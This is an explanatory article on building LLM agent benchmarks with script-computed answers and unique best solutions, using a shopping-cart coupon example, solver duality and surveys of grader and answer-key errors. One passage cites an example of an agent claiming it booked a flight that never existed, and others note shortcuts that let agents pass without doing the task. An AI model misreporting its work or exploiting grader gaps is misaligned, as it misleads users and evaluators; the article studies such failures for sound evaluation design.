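# Building LLM agent benchmarks with computed answers and a single best solution

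## What an agent benchmark consists of and how a score can be wrong

An agent is a language model that works on a request over several steps, calling tools such as a search function, a database query or a command line and reading the results until it stops. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well agents get work done with software. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing bugs in open-source programs, τ-bench on customer service for an airline or a shop, and OSWorld on operating a desktop computer. The main score is usually the share of tasks an agent passes. Developers quote it when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use it to choose between models.

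Older benchmarks mostly used multiple-choice questions, which a program can score by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one. An agent leaves behind a changed database, an edited file or a paragraph of text, so the designer has to decide in advance how a program will tell good results from bad ones. The designer also has to build the software in which the agent works. Mistakes in the scoring method or the software change the score for reasons unrelated to the agent.

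### The four parts of a task

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) divides a task into four parts, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to audit benchmarks. The instruction is the request in plain language. The environment is the simulated software and data, and the tools the agent uses to read and change them. The reference solution is a stored answer or sequence of tool calls that completes the task correctly. The grader is the code, or sometimes another language model, that decides whether an attempt passes.

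Suppose the instruction asks for the cheapest jacket and pair of shoes in an online shop, both above a minimum rating. Two jackets qualify, A (520) and B (600), as do two pairs of shoes, C (450) and D (480). A coupon takes 100 off any order of 1,000 or more.

| Cart | Sum of prices | Coupon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + C | 970 | does not apply | 970 |
| A + D | 1,000 | −100 | 900 |
| B + C | 1,050 | −100 | 950 |
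| B + D | 1,080 | −100 | 980 |

The reference solution is A + D. An agent that picks the cheapest jacket and the cheapest shoes gets A + C and overpays by 70.

The harness is the code that runs the agent. It starts an attempt by loading a fresh copy of the shop, giving the agent the instruction and a list of tools, and setting a limit on the number of steps. The agent searches for jackets and shoes, reads the terms of the coupon, puts A and D in the cart, applies the coupon and reports that it has finished. The harness records every tool call, result and message, and this record is called the trajectory. The contents of the shop after the agent stops are the final state. The grader reads the final state, finds A and D in the cart at a total of 900, compares that with the reference solution and returns a pass.

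The grader checks the cart because the agent's own account proves little. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight, when the task succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that a score measures the model and the harness together, since the same model can do better or worse with a different harness.

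### Three kinds of determinism

A task's ground truth is the result the benchmark counts as correct. It is deterministic when the same inputs and the same code always give the same answer. In the shop, a short script can list the four carts, apply the coupon rule and pick the lowest total, and anyone who reruns it will get A + D at 900. *Parsing the Stream* (2026), a study of how to record and read long agent runs, obtains its ground truth by building data around an answer known beforehand, computing the answer with an independent program, or deriving it mechanically from the log of a run.

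Benchmark papers use "deterministic" loosely. It can refer to a computed answer, a deterministic grader or a repeatable score, and a benchmark can have any one of these without the other two.

An error in a program can make its computed answers wrong, and rerunning the program repeats the error. If the shop's script left out the coupon, it would name A + C as the cheapest cart every time it ran. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports this kind of error in RuleArena Tax, where a program works out the tax owed from a set of forms. On one line of the form, the taxpayer must subtract one figure from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program left out the rule about entering zero. In one case it carried −1,090 forward and arrived at a refund of 387, when the correct answer was a payment of 703. Adding the missing rule changed 27 of the 300 stored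 answers. Rerunning the original program would not have exposed any of these errors. When Xiao and Cai reran the valuation code for OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, it reproduced the published values, including the ones that contradicted the benchmark's own final answers.

A deterministic grader always gives the same score to an identical record under an identical configuration (Flynt, 2026, *GroundEval*), but that score can be wrong every time. For example, a tax task in the legal benchmark LegalBench has a stored answer of $259,487, and its grader is meant to accept anything within about ten percent. But the grader deletes decimal points before it reads the number, so it turned $259,487.13 into 25,948,713 and rejected the response. When Xiao and Cai fixed that step and rescored the same responses to 96 such cases, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each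 of three models.

The grader can also be unstable even when the answers are stable. MCP-Atlas stores a list of factual claims for each task and uses a language model as a judge to check responses against it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave that judge identical input twice on 500 tasks, at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The two verdicts differed on 72 of the tasks.

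A score is repeatable if the same agent gets it again when it reruns the whole benchmark. Fixed answers and a fixed grader do not ensure this, because the agent's behavior varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs for each of several agents on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are graded by unit tests. For a single agent under fixed settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, because rounding and the batching of requests on the servers still change the model's output slightly, and a small early difference leads the agent to take different steps afterward.

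In *AgentLens* (2026), which combines a model judge with formal checks, the formal checks caused more of the variation between runs than the judge did. They accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the score over five runs of the model GLM-5.1, because the agent finished some tasks on one run and not on the next. How much a score varies depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on 50 OSWorld tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five runs and the same result every time on 48 of the tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three identical rounds.

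### Task validity and outcome validity

A benchmark score is supposed to measure an ability, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) gives two conditions for it to do so. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent did the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, seven lacked task validity and seven lacked outcome validity.

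Each condition is an "if and only if" statement, so it can fail in two directions. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested. For example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Task validity also fails when the task is impossible. One OSWorld task requires the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data.

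When outcome validity fails, the grader either accepts a wrong attempt (a false pass) or rejects a right one (a false fail). KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, produced false passes because its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the shape or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by about 31 percentage points. WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, produced a false fail when its answer check rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations from a forum.

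The battery task and the book task were both recorded as failures, but they need different repairs. On the battery task, the grader was right that the agent had not delivered, but the task was at fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction for 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failed. They judged that 16 were false fails and 7 resulted from broken tasks, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. They could not decide on another 5. Five of 23 WebArena failures were false, compared with none of 24 on WorkArena, whose grader inspects records in a business database. These samples are too small to settle much.

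Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not measure how often graders accept bad work. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on attempts known to be wrong or right. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, 27 of the 82 graders they audited accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a right one. Among the suspected faults that survived their review, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. A low score therefore does not prove that a benchmark is strict, because the same grader can fail good work on one task and pass bad work on another.

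### The faults behind wrong scores

Most wrong scores trace back to a handful of faults.

- An ambiguous request leaves out something that the grader checks, as when a Terminal-Bench task asked for a script without naming a file path and the tests looked for it in one particular place.
- A wrong answer key stores an incorrect result, like the database query that Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found counting kindergarten pupils in reply to a question about grades 1 through 12.
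- Tied solutions meet the request equally well while the grader knows only one of them, which would happen in the shop if shoes C cost 400, since B + C would then also come to 900.
- An unreachable reference solution needs something that the agent's tools cannot do, such as applying a coupon when no tool accepts one.
- A tool that misreports gives the agent false information, so that if the search tool showed jacket A at 620, an agent with faultless arithmetic would buy B + C.
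- A grader that checks the wrong thing can miss the point of the task, as in a TheAgentCompany assignment to tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it, where Xiao and Cai got full marks for replies that reversed the budget verdict but kept the totals.

Several of these are disagreements between parts that look fine on their own, a condition that Rana and Ivanov call artifact drift.

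### Why designers turned to scripts

Human experts wrote many of the earlier answer keys, and experts make mistakes. Jin and colleagues reviewed two benchmarks in which an agent turns a question into a database query. They found errors or ambiguities in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. They corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 agents on it. The score of one agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and its rank rose from seventh to first.

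Model judges can grade free text, but they tend to reward responses that look plausible. Flynt describes a response that two leading models scored at 0.85 or higher even though the agent had never retrieved the document its answer depended on. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with scripts that inspect the state of desktop programs. The scripts agreed more closely with human verdicts, especially when success depended on details that a screenshot does not show.

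The case against model judges has weakened somewhat as models have improved. In *SkillForgeBench* (October 2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with human graders on about 96% of decisions. *ShellBench* (November 2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of its 100 everyday tasks, on the grounds that string checks are too brittle for arbitrary text. That judge matched the human consensus on 250 of 278 sampled decisions on individual criteria, with 12 false passes and 16 false fails. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses a judge more cautiously. Code grades whatever it can, and for rendered scenes or music sessions, a judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the results.

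Grading by script takes a lot of work. Wei and colleagues had to equip 33 desktop applications with an average of 17.7 inspection commands each, though a coding agent wrote much of the code. The graders for the 82 tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited in Agents' Last Exam run to about 43,000 lines. Generating tasks from a common program reduces the work. Rana and Ivanov produced 300 tasks using about 40 hours of business-software experts' time for interviews and review. They report that TheAgentCompany took roughly 3,000 person-hours to produce 175. However, an error in one of the common program's business rules will affect every task built on that rule.

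Scripts also limit what a benchmark can test. A script can confirm that the cart holds A and D for 900, but not whether the shoes go with the jacket. Flynt deliberately excludes style, persuasion and creativity from his framework, and most designers who rely on code end up excluding them too, whether or not they say so.

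## Computing the correct answer with a script

A designer can get ground truth from a program in six main ways, without asking people to label each task. Many benchmarks combine two or more.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query over a frozen database | A fixed copy of the data and a query or formula | A number or a table | Questions about existing records |
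| Running reference actions | A starting state and a list of tool calls | The final state after those calls | Tasks that change records |
| Exhaustive enumeration | The options, the rules and the objective | Every permitted combination with its value | Choices with few enough combinations to list |
| Exact solver | The same, written as equations and inequalities | A best solution and a proof that nothing beats it | Large planning and scheduling problems |
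| Simulator with an event log | Starting conditions and rules | A record of everything that happened | Questions whose evidence lies in many documents |
| Answer first | A chosen answer | A problem that has this answer | Benchmarks that need a steady supply of new tasks |

### Queries over a frozen database

The designer writes a query or a formula, runs it on a fixed copy of the data and stores the result. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) does this for an agent that answers questions about readings from a continuous glucose monitor. For each question, the designers specify which functions to call and with which parameters. The number those functions return for a person's readings is the ground truth. Adding a similar question takes little extra work.

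The script and the agent have to read the same copy of the data. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) has 100 questions about Chicago's crime records, each with a reference SQL query. Every reference query ran on the same snapshot that the agents used. On a live database, new crime reports would soon make correct answers look wrong.

This method works only for questions with one definite answer. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) limits its 104 questions across 17 datasets to this kind, so it excludes open-ended analysis and statistical modeling.

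A query can also return a correct answer that the agent cannot find. *SynthCorp* (2026) generates a company's data together with a log that the agent never sees, and derives its questions from the log. A question stays in the benchmark only if it passes three checks. First, the agent must be able to learn about the complication the answer depends on from something it can see, such as a memo about a reorganized table. Second, the question must use business terms and not reveal table or column names. Third, the reference program must run without error and return a non-empty result, though a plausible wrong number would also pass this check.

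*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) applies the method to a whole generated company. The company's records are spread across many separate systems that describe the same entities, and a program computes the answers from those records.

### Running the reference actions

In some tasks, the agent has to change something, so the ground truth is a state of the database. τ-bench, for example, grades agents on the final state of its database. A program obtains the expected state by loading a fresh copy of the environment, running the reference tool calls and saving the result. In the shop, the calls would add A and D to the cart and apply the coupon. The saved state would hold a cart with a total of 900 and any side effects, such as the coupon now being marked as used. The environment's code produces those side effects, so the designer does not have to work them out by hand.

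However, the program does not check whether the designer chose the right actions. If the designer had written calls that put A and C in the cart, the program would have saved a cart at 970 as the correct result. If the hard part of a task is finding the right action, the designer needs another method to choose the reference actions.

### Enumerating the four carts

The shop has only four possible carts, so a script can price all of them.

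```
carts = empty list
for j in jackets with rating > minimum:      # A 520, B 600
    for s in shoes with rating > minimum:    # C 450, D 480
        total = j.price + s.price
        if total >= 1000:
            total = total - 100
        add (j, s, total) to carts
sort carts by total, lowest first
answer = first cart in the list
```

The sorted list is A + D at 900, B + C at 950, A + C at 970 and B + D at 980, so the answer is A + D.

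The script has to compare whole carts because the coupon depends on the order total. A simpler script would take the cheapest jacket and the cheapest shoes, A and C, and store 970, which would be correct if there were no coupon. But A + C is 30 short of the coupon threshold, and spending 30 more on shoes D takes 100 off the order. The task therefore tests more than sorting a list by price. Saving the full list of carts, not only its first line, is useful because the second total shows whether the best cart has a tie.

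Enumeration is easy to write and check, but each added category multiplies the number of possible carts. With ten categories of 20 products each, there are about ten trillion carts. At a million carts a second, the script would run for about four months.

### Exact solvers and their proofs

An exact solver can find the best combination of options without checking every one. The designer writes the options and rules as equations and inequalities, and the solver discards whole groups of combinations by proving that they contain nothing better than the best one found so far. *ConstraintBench* (2026) uses the commercial solver Gurobi to compute an optimal solution to each task before the task enters the benchmark. The business tasks in ERP-Bench also come with answers computed by a solver.

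For a linear program, the proof of optimality can be short enough to check by hand. A linear program is a problem in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums and the quantities may be fractions. *Convex Optimization Notes* gives the example of a person who needs to make at least 6 units of research progress and 9 units of course preparation. An hour of research-focused work yields 2 units of research and 1 of preparation, and adds 5 units of strain. An hour of course-focused work yields 1 unit of research and 2 of preparation, and adds 4 units of strain. If x₁ and x₂ are the hours of each, the problem is to minimize the total strain, 5x₁ + 4x₂, subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 9.

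The best plan is one hour of the first and four of the second, at a strain of 21. Doubling the first requirement and adding the second gives 5x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 21, which proves that no plan meeting both requirements can have a strain below 21. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the dual values of the two requirements. If a solver returns them with the plan, they serve as a certificate that anyone can check without rerunning the solver.

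Shopping cart problems involve whole items, and such problems seldom have a short proof that a solution is optimal. Solvers usually stop once their best solution is within a small tolerance of the proven bound on the optimum. A designer who needs the exact optimum has to set that tolerance to zero.

Solvers also work with rounded decimals. Dhiflaoui, Funke and colleagues (2003), in *Certifying and Repairing Solutions to Large LPs*, pointed out that the leading linear-programming solvers of the time did not guarantee that their solutions were optimal or even close to it. They wrote a program that checks a solver's result in exact arithmetic. Rounding hardly matters for a shop with a few whole-number prices, but it can matter for a problem with thousands of constraints.

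A solver proves only that an answer is the best one for the equations it was given. If the designer mistranslated the request into those equations, the certified answer is the best answer to a different problem. *ConstraintBench* therefore goes too far in presenting solver-made answers as the end of the data-quality problem in earlier benchmarks.

### A simulator's event log

The evidence needed for an office task is often spread across several documents. For example, if an agent has to explain why a customer's invoice includes a $200 credit, the cause might be in an incident report, the customer's complaint in an email and the amount in the invoice. If a language model invents all these documents, they may contradict each other, and then the question has no reliable answer.

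*OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) avoids this by separating the facts from the writing. It simulates a company day by day. An ordinary program decides which systems fail, who is on call and who leaves, and it logs each event with a time, the people involved and the relevant facts. Language models may propose activities, which the program accepts or rejects by fixed rules. The models also write the emails, chats and reports, using facts that the program puts in their prompts. None of the log's facts come from their prose. A 60-day simulation of a 41-person company produced 16,792 events and 4,788 documents.

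The $200 credit is an example from OrgForge. The log shows a 62.3-hour outage, from day 8 at 09:15 to day 10 at 23:32. The customer pays $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. The contract grants a credit of 2% of the monthly fee for each calendar day of an outage after the first, including partial days. This outage fell on three calendar days, so the credit is 5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = 200. A script that counted elapsed time instead of calendar days would give about $160. The log gives the outage's start and end times, but the designer still has to implement the contract rule correctly.

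For ten incidents, Flynt compared OrgForge's documents with ones that language models wrote from a short brief. When each model-written document drew on the earlier ones, the documents agreed with each other more often than documents written separately, but they were barely more faithful to the brief (0.54 against 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1). OrgForge's documents scored 0.996. An invented cause in the first model-written document spread to the rest. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the result shows why consistency among documents is poor evidence that they are true.

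Rerunning an OrgForge simulation with the same settings and random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, produces the same outages, departures and customer complaints. The details of each employee's day can change because language models help to plan them, and the wording of the documents changes every time. Flynt therefore requires that questions be answerable from the repeatable events alone.

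GroundEval, Flynt's framework for grading agents by the evidence they use, derives its answers from such a log. Its test set has 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 events. The questions are of three kinds, and the program computes the answers differently for each.

- To decide whether an employee could have known something on a given date, the program looks up which systems that person's role can open and which documents existed by then.
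- To decide whether something never happened, it searches for an event that should have had a follow-up, such as a customer escalation without a later report. A report absent from a real archive might only be lost, whereas one absent from the log was never written.
- To decide whether one event led to another, it pairs events of types that the designer has declared to be cause and effect. The two must share an identifier, such as a ticket number, and fall within a set period.

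Answers to the third kind of question are less well supported than the others. One sample question is whether a report would have appeared sooner if the company had resolved an escalation earlier. The log only records what happened, so the program applies the designer's declared rule about causes, without rerunning the simulated company with an earlier resolution.

The first kind also depends on a definition. In one case Flynt describes, the question was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent found that she had attended a meeting with both of them and answered yes. The stored answer was no, because her role cannot open meeting transcripts. If the discussion took place at a meeting she attended, many people would agree with the agent.

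A question with a correct answer may still fail to test what it should. In Flynt's 2026 tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.487 on the questions about absence when it had no access to the company's documents, and 0.359 when it could search them. On the causal questions, it averaged 0.220 without access and 0.063 with it. When an agent does better without the documents, the designer has reason to check whether the wording gives away the answer.

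### Choosing the answer first

In the remaining method, the designer picks the answer first and then builds a problem around it, using the same duality that lets a solver prove its result.

Suppose a buyer needs rice and can buy x₁ kilograms from one supplier and x₂ from another. The designer decides that the best plan will be x* = (2, 0), or two kilograms from the first supplier and none from the second. The designer then builds the rest of the problem in four steps.

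1. The requirement will have the form x₁ + x₂ ≥ b. The chosen plan should just meet it, so b = 2 + 0 = 2.
2. The designer picks a dual value of 3 for the requirement. This is what each required kilogram adds to the lowest possible cost.
3. The designer picks reduced costs of (0, 1), which are the amounts by which each supplier's price exceeds the dual value. The reduced cost has to be zero for a supplier that the plan uses. For an unused supplier it can be zero or more.
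4. Each price is the dual value plus the reduced cost, so the prices are 3 + 0 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4.

The finished problem is to minimize 3x₁ + 4x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and x ≥ 0. Its optimum is 6, and the proof takes one line:

3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂) + x₂ ≥ 3 × 2 + 0 = 6.

Every permitted plan costs at least 6 and the chosen plan costs exactly 6, so the designer has proved that the chosen plan is optimal without calling a solver.

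Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A²utoLPBench*, generate linear programs in this way, though theirs ask for a maximum. A typical story is a factory that chooses how much of each product to make. The generator draws a plan x of whole numbers from 1 to 5 and a table A, which gives the amount of each resource that a unit of each product uses. It also draws a positive dual value for each resource, and these form the list λ. It then sets the available resources to b = Ax and the profits to c = Aᵀλ. For any other plan x′ that stays within the resources,

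cᵀx′ = λᵀAx′ ≤ λᵀb = λᵀAx = cᵀx,

so no plan earns more than the chosen one. Ren and colleagues keep every quantity in the plan above zero, which makes all the reduced costs zero. The rice example has a zero in its plan and needs the extra step of choosing reduced costs. Their proof fixes the best value but does not rule out a tie between plans.

A language model then turns each set of numbers into a word problem, but the proof does not cover the text. A program checks that every number appears somewhere in the text. The check is weak because the entries of A are all between 1 and 5 and could easily appear in the wrong places.

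Scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the problem text. In 2026 tests on problems with 40 products and 40 resources, MiMo-V2.5 solved about 92% and DeepSeek-V4 about 8% when MiMo-V2.5 had written the text. Neither model solved any when DeepSeek-V4 had written it, although the generator drew the numbers by the same procedure in both cases. Ren and colleagues note that some texts list all the limits together at the end, while others scatter them through the description, which makes them harder to read correctly in problems this large.

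Answer-first construction also works for choices among separate items. *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a timetable or shopping plan of 35 slots and hides up to 21 of them. Each hidden slot has 25 candidates, one of which is the intended item. Some of the others break a rule for that slot, such as a price limit. The rest are decoys that satisfy the slot's rules but push the whole plan over a limit, such as total price. With 21 hidden slots there are more than 10²⁹ ways to fill the plan, too many to list, but the generator doesn't have to search them because it starts from the answer. It accepts a decoy only after checking that the plan breaks a limit with that decoy in place, no matter which of the decoys already accepted for other slots are chosen with it.

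### Truth in scientific data

In science, the correct answer can depend on which data and model the designer accepts. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses three sources of truth for 403 tasks about weather, farming, air quality and other environmental subjects.

For the most direct tasks, a fixed sequence of calculations over public climate data, satellite images and maps produces the answer. For questions about interventions, the answer comes from simulators of crops, traffic, building energy and similar systems. The agent is supposed to run the simulator once for the baseline and once for the changed scenario, keeping all other settings the same. A simulated crop yield is correct only in the sense that this simulator returns it for these inputs, and a real field could yield a different amount.

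In the third group of tasks, the agent reconstructs a number from a published paper or report. TerraBench stores two values for each number. Document truth is the published number and its location in the document. Execution truth is the number that the benchmark's own tools produce from public data. The two may differ, for example when the original study used measurements that are not public. Annotators are not allowed to copy the published number into the computed result to make them match. Depending on the task, they look for an exact reproduction, an approximate one, agreement in structure or agreement on a related quantity. Each number also has its own tolerance, which annotators review to make sure it is neither unrealistically strict nor too generous.

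### How scripts go wrong

One missing character can make a formula wrong. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) describes a question in the text-to-SQL benchmark Spider about which airlines have at least 10 flights. The stored query selects airlines with more than 10, so it omits any with exactly 10. In the shop example, if the script made the same mistake and applied the coupon only to orders above 1,000, instead of to orders of at least 1,000, A + D would miss the discount and cost 1,000. The script would then store B + C, at 950, as the answer.

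The stored answer can become wrong if somebody edits the environment after the script has run. If the price of jacket A rose to 560, the best cart would be A + C, because that cart would now reach the coupon threshold and cost 910. The stored answer would still be A + D. Rerunning the script after every change to the data prevents this.

Rounding can change whether an option qualifies. Suppose the user wants ratings above 4.0, and a third jacket costs 400 and has a stored rating of 4.04. The script counts the jacket as eligible and finds a cart that costs 850. If the shop's page displays the rating as 4.0, a careful agent will leave that jacket out and fail the task.

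A bug is hardest to notice when the answer script and the environment share it. The script and the shop's checkout may, for example, call the same pricing function. If that function has the wrong coupon threshold, the checkout charges 1,000 for A + D and the script returns B + C as the best cart. An automatic comparison between the two finds no mismatch. The only sign of the error is the coupon text, which sets the minimum order for the discount at 1,000.

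### Writing the script twice

A second implementation can expose these bugs if its author works from the instruction and the rules and has not seen the first script. Using a different technique, such as a database query instead of a loop, also helps. In the shop example, the first script would return B + C at 950 and the second A + D at 900. Someone would then need to read the coupon's terms to find out which is right.

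The test data has to include cases where a bug would change the result. The threshold error shows up in the shop only because A and D add up to exactly 1,000. A designer can run both scripts on many invented shops and make sure some carts total 999, 1,000 and 1,001.

*SALUS* (2026) uses language-model agents as the second programmers to audit text-to-SQL benchmarks. Several agents write their own queries for a question, and the system compares their results with those of the stored query. It ignores harmless differences, such as column order or tiny decimal discrepancies. Its 43 task-level checks look for things such as a query that crashes, a different number of rows, or a percentage where the other result has a fraction. *SALUS* treats agreement among the agents as weak evidence and estimates each agent's reliability separately. This caution makes sense because language models, like human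 programmers, can misread a question in the same way.

A second calculation can only check the steps that come after its starting point. Ren and colleagues ran a standard solver on all 256 of their published problems, and each result matched the stored optimum to within one part in ten thousand. The solver received the original numbers, though, so this tested the algebra but not the word problems. To test those as well, someone would have to rebuild the equations from the text alone.

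### What human labels cost

Hand-labeled optimization problems often contain errors. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports error rates of at least 26.4% in NL4Opt and at least 54.0% in IndustryOR, two collections of word problems. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) cites estimates of at least 8.13% for the easy part of a third collection, MAMO, and 23.7% for the complex part. *OptiMind* (2025) found errors in half of IndustryOR's test problems. For that paper, professors and doctoral students spent a month correcting the benchmarks, going over each one four times.

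*OptiMind* also found errors in 41% of the test problems in OptMATH, even though that benchmark comes from an automated pipeline. The faults across the benchmarks included missing data, ambiguous descriptions, confusion over whether a quantity must be a whole number, problems with no solution, and wrong answers. Most of these are in the problem's text, so computing the answer with a script does not fix them.

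A computed answer can also depend on human work for each question, as a human label does. In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a person usually writes a query for each question, and a database runs it to compute the answer. These queries can be long, averaging 161.8 words and symbols in Spider 2.0-Snow, one of the two benchmarks in which Jin, Zhu and colleagues found widespread errors. Mistakes differ from one query to the next, so a reviewer has to check every query. When a single program produces all the answers, a reviewer can concentrate on that program, and correcting a mistake in it fixes every answer the mistake affected.

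Generated problems can be cheap. Ren and colleagues estimate that, at May 2026 list prices, having a language model write up a typical problem would cost about $0.0015 with DeepSeek-V4 and about $0.019 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Producing all 256 problems took them about 12 minutes. These figures exclude the work of designing the generator and depend on every problem having the same mathematical form.

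TerraBench shows how much work it takes to build a benchmark when each task needs its own calculation. Programs computed most of its answers, yet building it took about 117 person-days, or more than two hours of expert time per task. Nguyen and colleagues began with 792 candidate questions and kept 403. Three quarters of those needed more than one run before the reference calculation was acceptable. When two annotators independently reviewed 50 candidates, they disagreed on whether six were acceptable.

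## Making one solution the only best one

A script can find a cheapest cart without checking whether another cart costs the same. If two carts tie, the script stores whichever it lists first, and a grader that compares carts will reject the other if an agent submits it. Designers therefore check each task for ties and change either the task or the grader when they find one.

### What has to be unique

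"One solution" can mean one answer, one final state or one path. In the shop, the answer is the lowest total, 900. The final state is a cart that holds A, D and the coupon. The path is the series of tool calls that filled the cart. If two different carts cost 900, the answer is still unique but the final state is not. Even if only one cart costs 900, many paths lead to it, since the agent can add the shoes before the jacket or read the coupon terms first.

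Only the part of the solution that the grader compares has to be unique. If the user asks for the lowest possible price, a tie between carts does no harm when the grader checks only the price, but it makes a grader that compares carts fail correct answers. A grader that compares tool calls needs a task with only one correct sequence of calls, which is the hardest kind of uniqueness to arrange.

Some differences between solutions should not count, such as the order of items in a cart or whether the order number is 1042 or 1043. The designer has to decide which differences to ignore and apply that decision both when testing for ties and when grading. Duplicate records need particular care. Suppose two sellers stock jacket A at 520, and the shop lists it under two product numbers. The user would accept either listing, but a grader that compares product numbers would reject one of them. The designer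 can delete one of the listings or have the grader treat the two as equal.

### Forbidding the best solution and solving again

A simple test for ties works with any exact solver. Let f(x) be the cost of a solution x.

1. Solve the task and record the best solution, x\*, and its cost, f(x\*).
2. Add a rule that forbids x\* and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Solve again to get the second-best solution, x₂.
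4. Compute the margin, f(x₂) − f(x\*).

For a task that minimizes cost, a positive margin means that x\* is the only best solution, and a margin of zero means a tie. A negative margin means that the first run missed the best solution, because of a bug or because the solver stopped too early. For a task that maximizes something, the margin is f(x\*) − f(x₂). If the second run proves that no solution is left, x\* is the only solution that meets the requirements. ACE-Bench aims for this by adding only decoys that break a limit.

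In the shop, forbidding A + D leaves B + C as the cheapest cart at 950, so the margin is 50. The script that lists all four carts shows this in its second line. A solver needs the prohibition as an inequality. Let a, b, c and d equal 1 if the product is in the cart and 0 if it is not. The best cart has a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, and this rule excludes it:

(1 − a) + b + c + (1 − d) ≥ 1.

Each term equals 1 when the new cart differs from A + D in that product, so the rule requires at least one difference. The rule should cover only what the grader compares. If the user holds two identical coupons and the rule treats them as different, the solver can swap one for the other, keep A and D, and report a tie that doesn't matter.

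A designer who wants a margin of at least m can replace the second optimization with a check for any other solution whose objective value is below f(x\*) + m. If the solver proves that none exists, the margin is large enough. If it runs out of time before finding one or proving that none exists, the check is inconclusive.

The test fails when quantities can be fractions. Forbidding the best plan then leaves others that differ from it slightly and cost almost the same, so the margin shrinks to zero even if the best plan is unique. The dual values and reduced costs can show whether it is unique instead. In the rice example, the second supplier has a reduced cost of 1, so every kilogram bought there adds 1 to the bill, and buying both kilograms from the first supplier is the only best plan. If both suppliers charged 3, every way of splitting the order would cost 6.

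A similar check works for the factory problems that Ren and colleagues generate. Every resource has a positive dual value, so any best plan x′ must use up every resource (Ax′ = b). Only one plan does this if the columns of A are linearly independent, which a few lines of code can check. Independence means that no product's resource needs are a weighted sum of the other products' needs.

### Repairing a tie

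If jacket B cost 550 instead of 600, B and C would add up to exactly 1,000. The coupon would then apply and the cart would cost 900, so the task would have two right answers.

One repair is to change the data. The table shows the totals for four prices of jacket B.

| Price of B | A + C | A + D | B + C | B + D | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 970 | 900 | 950 | 980 | 50 |
| 560 | 970 | 900 | 910 | 940 | 10 |
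| 550 | 970 | 900 | 900 | 930 | 0 |
| 549 | 970 | 900 | 999 | 929 | 29 |

Raising the price of B restores a single best cart. Lowering it by 1 also works, because B + C then misses the coupon threshold and its total jumps from 900 to 999. Jumps like this make the effect of an edit hard to predict, so the designer should rerun the whole test after each edit.

Another repair is to add a constraint. If the user also wants a waterproof jacket and only A is waterproof, both carts with B no longer qualify and the margin becomes 70. But the agent then has only two carts to compare instead of four, so the task is easier. The shop's data must also record which jackets are waterproof, or the agent can't find out.

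The designer can also state a tie-break in the instruction, such as "if two carts cost the same, choose the one with the cheaper jacket." This selects A + D, since jacket A costs 520 and jacket B costs 550. If the tie-break appears only in the grader, the agent has to guess. A tie-break can also end in a tie, as "choose the cart with fewer items" would here, because both carts have two. To check a tie-break, the designer fixes the total cost at 900, finds the cart with the cheapest jacket, excludes that cart and solves again. The jacket in the second solution costs 30 more, so the margin on the tie-break is 30.

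### How large the margin should be

Any positive margin makes the best solution unique in principle, but the agent may not see exactly the same prices as the script. A page may round them, or a currency conversion may shift them slightly. If every price can be off by up to e, the difference between two carts with no products in common can be off by up to 4e, since four prices enter the comparison. The margin should therefore be more than 2 if the page rounds to whole units (e = 0.5), and more than 20 if it rounds to the nearest ten (e = 5).

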